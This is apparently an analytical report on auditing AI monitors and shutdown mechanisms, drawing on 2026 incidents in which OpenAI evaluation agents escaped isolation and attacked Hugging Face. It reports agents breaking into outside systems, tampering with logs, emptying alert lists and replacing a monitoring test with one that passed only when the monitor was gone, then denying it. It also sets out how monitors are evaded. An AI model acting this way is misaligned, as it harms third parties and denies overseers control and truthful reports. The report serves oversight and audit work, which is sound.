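When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company's records had been enough to identify the attacker. The agents' connection to the attack emerged only after the alert on 19 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation.

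The exposure time depends on which function an auditor measures. If the function is responding to an alert, it was missing for 22 days, from 27 June to 19 July. If it is keeping agents off the internet, the agents first got past it on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. The weaknesses they used must have existed earlier, perhaps since OpenAI installed the service, much as Oconee's breakers had been unsuitable from the start. OpenAI's tests of the isolated environment had not revealed these weaknesses.

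OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's companion article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". The stronger wording seems right, at least for 27 June, when responders already knew that isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network.

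### Safeguards switched off for a test

OpenAI already had monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. To find this gap, an auditor would have had to ask which activities the monitors covered, because asking only whether they existed would have produced a reassuring answer.

OpenAI had also deliberately switched off other safeguards. The models its customers use have instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that discourage or block dangerous actions, but staff run hacking tests without many of these to measure everything the model can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

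OpenAI's testers relied on the isolated environment while the other safeguards were off. As with the maintenance on Cooper's Loop B, this was reasonable only if the remaining protection worked, and the isolation had a latent failure. Leaving every safeguard on would spoil the measurement, but a monitor that only watches and raises alerts would not stop the model from showing what it can do. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all tests in which its more capable models use tools. When it later replayed the record of the incident, the new monitors raised an alert at a point before the break-in.

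### Anthropic's audit of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company was looking for cases where Claude had done so from an environment that should have been sealed.

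On the first day, staff found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which models gained access to three organisations' real systems. In the most serious, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If staff had read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000. Random spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare breakouts, although they may reveal a fault that affects many runs, such as an open internet connection.

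All six runs used environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew this until the audit. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

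Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Like OpenAI, it had run the tests without the safeguards it normally provides with its models. The runs that led to incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so even a slow monitor would have had time to raise an alert.

The audit also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic explains that the AI agents it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, which contained the incident. Staff found these runs in August, six to eight months after the incident, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

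Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incident. It covered only Anthropic's own records, and the UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved.

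Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Later, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript of its incident, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have treated what the models wrote as proof of what they believed. A reactor's event printout can be incomplete or wrong, but auditors of AI systems also have to assess models' explanations of their own behaviour, and treat them as evidence that may be unreliable.

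Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by the start of September, but some remained on hold until staff could review it or update the monitoring tools.

### Whether automated detection had found nothing

In September 2026, The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had found breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, but "not once by automated detection". The article appeared after two outside researchers searched the web in late August and found more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki for programmers, where OpenAI agents had exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions.

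The developers' own accounts, and later reporting, give a more mixed picture:

| Breakout | How it came to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access in May | An internal team saw some of it | Short, but the warning did not reach the right leaders |
| OpenAI: takeover of the package service on 26 June | Automated alert on 27 June | One day, but the test continued |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in from 11 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an automated alert at OpenAI on 19 July | Eight days until OpenAI's alert |
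| OpenAI: German wiki in May | Outside researchers; OpenAI already knew | About three months until the researchers found it |
| Anthropic: three incidents, the earliest in April | Audit | Up to three or four months |
| Anthropic: one incident in January | Follow-up to the audit | Six to eight months |
| OpenAI: internet access during training in September | Automated alert | Up to 15 minutes |

The claim was wrong when The Next Web published it. OpenAI's August report had already described the alert of 27 June, which led responders to the message board, and the alert of 19 July, which led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. "Manual audit" also describes Anthropic's search poorly, because the search relied heavily on AI.

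No automated alert led OpenAI to contain its agents in time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, and none revealed Anthropic's incidents to Anthropic. An outside system did react to one of Anthropic's incidents. When a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of software, PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run the package, and Anthropic did not learn of the incident until its audit.

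The researchers' discovery of the wiki doesn't establish that OpenAI's own systems had missed it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the news broke on 4 September, but it is not clear how they found out.

In the September case in the last row, a model reached the live internet during training through a configuration error. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, but it is a single success that the company chose to publish, so it is weak evidence of what share of breakouts the monitors catch.

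Quick review is not enough, since people also reviewed the June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This addresses the June failure more directly than a faster monitor would, because staff are now told to pause the activity if they are still unsure. In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

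### When written reasoning becomes less informative

OpenAI says that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning staying informative and legible, so the company aims to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning during training.

The pressure comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader reads the model's reasoning and deducts points for any mention of a shortcut, such as looking up an answer instead of working it out. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, and training can encourage either because both raise the score.

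*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

For a monitor, the effect is a loss of test coverage. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and none of the others. Before the penalty it would catch 0.95 × 88.8, or about 84 per cent of all shortcuts. Afterwards it would catch 0.95 × 63.6, or about 60 per cent. The share it misses would rise from 16 to 40 per cent, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

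The usual checks would not reveal this problem. The monitor would still be running, so its heartbeat signal would continue. It would also still catch bad behaviour in old transcripts, because the model had described what it was doing in them, but those examples no longer match the real data. People might even mistake a fall in alerts for better behaviour. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the model's reasoning with independent evidence of what it did.

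OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), but a new automated check found that some training runs had done so by accident. The error affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

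The two errors may have had different effects because the graders rewarded different things or put different amounts of pressure on the reasoning. We therefore can't conclude from OpenAI's result that accidental grading is generally harmless, or from Google's that it always causes serious damage. Correcting the grader protects later training runs but doesn't change the models already trained with it. If those models' reasoning has become less informative, the exposure time continues until the developer retrains or retires them.

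A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when there is no known training error. Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its three original incidents. Those that read the reasoning afterwards caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic considered this incident the most concerning of the three, so a count of two out of three overstates how well the monitors performed.

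Some models can also hide their reasoning from monitors when they have a motive to. The commentator thezvi draws this conclusion in *Gemini 4 Argon* from Google's safety report on that model, but adds that hiding its reasoning makes the model worse at hard tasks. Monitors may therefore catch harmful acts that require a lot of reasoning more reliably than simple ones.

### How much outside reviewers could check

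The public timelines of these incidents come mostly from the companies involved. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

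OpenAI set the investigation's period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers. The sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July fell outside that period. The decision on 27 June fell within it, but the questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. The investigation therefore provides good independent evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why the company took so long to stop them.

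The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their records. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Comparing two records is a much stronger check than trusting either one alone, but agents also communicated in places that neither record covered.

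The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes took a while to notice. The reviewers could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

Agents may also have altered some of the records. METR estimates that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, all in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. METR thinks serious tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that METR received.

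OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the company allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting reviewers in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure is useful, but reviewers who depend on developers' invitations have an incentive to be lenient.

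METR and Redwood also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during a separate pilot review that summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what the company had removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed all the problems that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were without the full report.

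Other agreements have given companies even more control over what the public learns. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies in an earlier pilot could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, so a company that disliked the findings could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. The companies could not veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

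Anthropic has offered better terms in some respects. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Its agreement with METR on the 2026 incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which matters because Anthropic's first search had missed the January incident.

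These arrangements are still voluntary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another missing safeguard revealed in one of Anthropic's own risk reports. It notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of such reports but has not done so.

American law requires nuclear plants to report serious failures, but no American law required OpenAI to disclose the German wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

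## Auditing the monitors of a deployed AI system

A monitor protects people only if the system logs what an AI agent did, the log reaches the monitor, the monitor detects the problem, an alert goes out, and a person acts on it. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had connected OpenAI's reasoning monitors to the tests in which the agents escaped. Staff received an alert from another security tool in June but let the tests continue.

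If each of these five links worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A developer that measured only how often its monitor recognises bad behaviour would report 95 per cent.

### Five links that can each fail

An auditor therefore needs a separate definition of success for each link, a way to test it, and records that show how it performed in the past:

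| Link | It works if | Test | Records an audit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system logs the activity | Every run leaves a complete record of its inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs | Carry out a known list of actions and compare it with the log | Billing and network records; changes to the logging software |
| The log reaches the monitor | The monitor reads every part of every run it should cover, within a set time | Compare the runs started with the runs monitored | Both lists, with identifiers and times; changes to the monitor's settings |
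| The monitor recognises the problem | It flags a stated share of known bad behaviour without swamping staff with false alarms | Seeded tests and replay tests | Test cases and results; versions of the monitor's model and instructions |
| An alert goes out | Somebody on duty receives it within a set time | Trigger a real alert and confirm that it arrived | Lists of recipients and changes to them; delivery receipts |
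| A person acts | Staff stop the activity, or establish that it is harmless, within a set time | An unannounced drill | Times of each page and decision; the reason for each dismissal |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents broke part of the monitoring process during ordinary engineering work. In one, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, without posting anything there. The agent eventually decided that this ban also covered safety alerts, and a second agent working for it emptied the lists of people who receive those alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. An auditor who looked only at the monitor's output would have found it working normally, but comparing the recorded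 findings with the alerts delivered would have revealed the fault.

In the other case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one software system into another. Its migration removed the monitor and replaced the automatic test that ensured monitoring with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not. Auditors therefore need their own copies of such tests, stored where the agents cannot edit them.

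Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents have also started new deployments without monitoring on several occasions. OpenAI was still monitoring the agents themselves, but not the work they had started. The company plans to require a monitoring safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

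False alarms weaken the human response to alerts, because staff cannot answer every page at any hour. OpenAI wakes people at night only for alerts from the training of its most advanced models. For most other work, alerts page staff only during office hours, and the company has switched paging off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. An office-hours alert raised at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The Hugging Face break-in came from evaluations, so an alert about a similar break-in today might also have to wait. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

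When customers use a developer's models, the person who responds to an alert may not work for the developer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's external monitoring does not routinely pass cases to the company's reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. An auditor checking whether anyone responded needs those customers' records.

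### Comparing runs started with runs monitored

An auditor can find runs of an AI system that its monitor missed by comparing a list of every run that started with a list of every run the monitor examined. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. The auditor matches the lists by identifier and investigates any run that appears on only one of them.

The list of runs started has to come from outside the monitoring system, or it may omit the same runs as the system's own records. Billing records for computing power are a good source, because even a deployment that an agent launched without permission uses computing power. A register of approved deployments would not include it.

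Matching the list of sessions against the list of monitored sessions can miss gaps within a session. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026, they found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor had not been checking one type of event that occurs in long sessions, so a session could appear on both lists although the monitor had read only part of it. To find such gaps, an auditor has to compare the number of messages and actions in each log with the number that the monitor read. OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the reviewers found and is still working on one. METR originally reported that all of them were fixed, but corrected this on 29 October.

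The auditor also has to decide what counts as monitored. OpenAI screens much of its traffic with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Anything the probes flag goes to a second model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and actions. A random 5 per cent of what the probes pass also goes to the second model, since the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes miss one kind completely, each case has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the second model, and it would take 59 cases for a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. The random sample is therefore likely to reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare, serious one. Training runs of the most advanced models and internal Codex traffic go straight to the second model.

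### Planting known cases

Reconciliation shows that the monitor received a log, but not that it would have detected a problem in it. Testers can check this with a seeded test, in which they place a known example of bad behaviour in the data stream and see whether the monitor reports it.

The test's coverage depends on where the seed enters. If testers give a prepared transcript directly to the monitor, they learn only whether the monitor detects the problem. If they start a run by the ordinary route, with a script that carries out harmless imitations of forbidden actions, they also test the logging, the connection to the monitor, the alert and the response. They should count a success only when the case reaches a person who makes the right decision, because a later filter can discard what the monitor flagged.

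Testers need to label each seeded run so that they can call off the response before staff shut down real work, and they should hide the label from both the monitor and the responders. They also need to record when the case passes each link, and to keep seeded runs out of training data, because models might otherwise learn what the tests look like.

New seeds can come from agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving auditor agents large amounts of computing power to vary a task until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Each discovery can become a fixed test, and OpenAI also uses the process to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failure.

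OpenAI tests its monitors with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts as well as recorded incidents. Its October description of the system gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot use these tests to estimate how much the monitors miss.

### Replaying a past incident

A replay test runs a current monitor over the record of a past incident to see whether and when it would have raised an alert. OpenAI ran one on the Hugging Face incident. According to NDTV Profit, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to interrupt the agents. OpenAI's published timeline puts agents back on the internet by 8 July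 and inside Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about three days later, so it is unclear which escape the 30 minutes are counted from.

The result shows that the new monitors can recognise this incident, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. While investigating the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, they were tested on behaviour they had already been improved to catch.

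Even without this advantage, one success in one attempt is weak evidence that a monitor works. A monitor with only a 5 per cent chance of catching an incident would pass such a test one time in 20. The Hugging Face incident was also unusually conspicuous because it involved about 1,200 agents. A monitor with a 0.5 per cent chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, would almost certainly miss an agent working alone but would have a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the 1,200.

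A replay also leaves most of the monitoring chain untested. Because the tester gives the record directly to the monitor, a replay could not reveal that a monitor is disconnected, as OpenAI's were from those evaluations. It does not show what the person who receives the alert would do, either.

In another kind of replay, the model acts again instead of the monitor reading an old record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, after the model found ways around its restrictions. OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the forbidden actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity.

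This method tests whether a safeguard can intervene in time. If the safeguard doesn't intervene during a rerun, it may have failed, or the model may not have misbehaved again. According to a footnote, the model might not repeat its misbehaviour because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. An auditor should therefore count only the reruns in which the model misbehaved.

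OpenAI published that account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators connected the Hugging Face break-in to agents in evaluations that had no such monitors. OpenAI's statement covered only the monitored deployment of one model, not those evaluations.

The live case in September, when a monitor flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, is better evidence than either replay because nobody knew beforehand that there was an incident to find. It also led OpenAI to pause the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Replays are most useful as a routine check after somebody changes the monitor. If the new version misses an old incident, something has gone wrong. Testers can learn more from a successful replay if they hide some incidents from the people who tune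 the monitor.

### A worked example: 4 per cent of runs

Imagine a company whose agents carry out 50,000 runs a day. An engineer adds a new route for starting runs, perhaps through a different internal tool, and forgets to connect it to the monitor. The new route carries 4 per cent of the runs, and nobody notices for 60 days. The number of unmonitored runs is

0.04 × 50,000 × 60 = 120,000.

If one run in 100,000 involves a serious event, such as an agent breaking into another system, the company should expect 1.2 of them in the gap. The chance of at least one is about 70 per cent. The rate and the expected number could both be higher if staff use the new route mainly for their most capable agents.

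During those 60 days, the monitor's unavailability is 4 per cent averaged over all runs, but 100 per cent for runs on the new route.

Reconciliation would expose the gap on the first day, because 50,000 runs started and the monitor examined 48,000. Seeded tests might also find it. If testers spread 50 seeds at random across all the runs, the chance that at least one takes the new route is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87.

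It would take 74 seeds to raise this to 95 per cent. If the testers send all 50 on the day after the change, they will probably find the gap at once, but if they spread them evenly over the 60 days, the first seed will reach it after about a month on average. If they always start their seeds by the old route, perhaps because their script is older than the new tool, none will reach the gap, however many they send.

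Real monitors miss some of the seeds they receive, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose this one normally catches 90 per cent, so the testers expect it to catch 45 of 50 seeds. The gap lowers the rate to 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 per cent, and the expected catch to about 43. But a monitor with no gap would catch 43 or fewer about 23 per cent of the time by chance. Testers who looked only at the total would need roughly 470 seeds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

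Splitting the results by route makes the same gap obvious:

| How the testers send 50 seeds | Caught on the old route | Caught on the new route |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 43 of 48 | 0 of 2 |
| Half by each route | About 22 or 23 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

If the monitor were working on the new route, it would miss two seeds out of two only once in 100 attempts, and three out of three only once in 1,000. Testers therefore learn more from a few seeds on every route than from hundreds sent without recording the route. They need to weight the results by traffic before quoting an overall detection rate, because sending half the seeds down a route that carries 4 per cent of the runs makes that rate look far too low.

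Testing by route requires a complete list of routes, but any given list may omit a forgotten route. The auditor can build the list from billing records, or pick real runs at random from those records and send a seed by the route each one used.

The exposure time starts when the route opened, because no test had ever succeeded on it. If the company logged the 120,000 runs, it can put them through the monitor once it knows about the gap, an option Cooper's engineers did not have. At a 90 per cent detection rate, the monitor should find 1.08 of the expected 1.2 serious events and miss 0.12. This is too late to prevent any harm, but it gives the company evidence of what happened instead of a guess. If the new route also bypassed the logging, the company will have to rely on network records and outside reports.

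### How far to trust a passed test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. Several objections to the tests above come from the institute's findings and the developers' own reports.

One objection is that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. In one test from the institute's December findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

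This is a serious problem for tests of how a model behaves, but less so for seeded tests of a monitor, because no agent has a chance to hide the bad behaviour if testers write it themselves. However, the monitor is usually a model too, and it might flag a seed because the transcript looks artificial. Testers can reduce this risk by making seeds from real transcripts with small changes, and can check for it by adding equally artificial transcripts in which nothing bad happens. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to the style.

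Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a test will score them and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could be used to rank models even when the rates they measured differed from those in real use.

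Missing or altered logs would undermine both reconciliation and replays. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully altered it. The best defence is to copy each log, as the agent acts, to a separate system that agents cannot write to or edit, and to compare it with evidence of a different kind. For sensitive work, OpenAI's system already checks transcripts against network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to page someone. OpenAI has also promised some customers that it will not retain their data, which limits what a monitor can consider and leaves a later auditor with little to examine.

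Adding a second monitor may help less than it seems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If two monitors use the same underlying model, they may fail to recognise the same things, which is the kind of shared failure that the beta factor describes. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of 200 seeds. If their misses are independent, about two seeds will get past both. If testers find that both missed the same 12, the second monitor has reduced the miss rate only from 10 to 6 per cent.

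Using a different model for the second monitor should reduce the overlap in what the two monitors miss, but it may also make the second monitor weaker. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. It attributes part of the difference to having tuned the instructions for Sol. A weaker monitor can still be worth adding if it catches what the stronger one misses, so testers should run both on the same seeds and count the misses they share. A network alarm that uses no language model may add more than either.

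The hardest objection to answer is that an audit's results expire when the model changes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

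One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute measured this with mathematics problems rated by how long they would take a strong competition student. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's written reasoning.

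The institute also asked models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all episodes. These results show that the share of attempts ending in an undetected escape can triple when a new model arrives. They are not an estimate for ordinary use, because the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

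Seeds made from an older model's transcripts would not reveal this change, because the monitor would still catch them. A new model, like any other software change, should therefore trigger a new round of tests, with fresh seeds that imitate the new model's behavior. The old seeds are still useful for comparison. If the monitor catches them but misses the new ones, the agents have become harder to monitor. If it misses both, the monitor itself may be broken. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development and requires a safety review before a model advances. This is the right time to test, but a review that relied on old seeds could approve a monitor that no longer works.

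### What the law would reveal

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant sets of rules. One applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for most such systems. These rules would not normally cover a developer's internal coding agents.

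Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a company that deleted its logs after exactly six months might have had none left from January.

The Act's other set of rules covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that accompanies the Act sets the deadlines, which range from two to 15 days. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a monitor missed 120,000 runs, the failure would not count as a serious incident unless somebody traced one of these harms to it.

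California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law has no general requirement to keep logs of what agents do.

Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Astra agent that denied removing its monitor might meet the first part of this definition, but a case from routine engineering work probably would not show the higher risk. An engineer forgetting to connect a new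 route would not meet any part of the definition.

SB 53 may still apply indirectly when a monitor fails silently. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent, a 60-day gap in monitoring would break that promise and could lead to a penalty. But the law does not require the developer to report the gap, so the state would probably learn of it only if the developer or a whistleblower disclosed it.

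The reporting rule for American nuclear plants is broader, because it covers some hidden failures that never caused harm. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report any period in which its monitoring fell below a stated level, and the dates when the gap began and was discovered. This rule would still not reveal failures in a monitor that nobody had tested, because a company cannot report a gap it doesn't know about. The law would also have to require the tests, as an American reactor's licence does.

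## Testing whether an AI system can be stopped

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI staff began stopping the company's hacking tests about five and a half hours after a security tool reported that agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. A monitor can only raise the alert, so an auditor also needs to know whether the system would stop when ordered to, and how long the last agent would take to stop.

### What counts as stopped

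A shutdown mechanism works if an authorized person can order a stop, every running copy halts, no queued work starts later, and the system loses its access rights, all within a stated time. A test that checks only whether one copy of a model halts is incomplete in the same way as a test that checks only whether Cooper's pumps start.

Halting every copy of an AI system can be hard. Large online services often use software that restarts any program that crashes, and it will also restart copies halted in an emergency unless the stop command also disables restarts. A job that an agent scheduled earlier can start a new copy after all the running copies have been halted. Halting an agent also does not halt programs it has started on another company's server.

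An auditor should count a stop that reaches 99 per cent of 1,200 agents as a failure, because it leaves 12 running and any of them may be able to start more.

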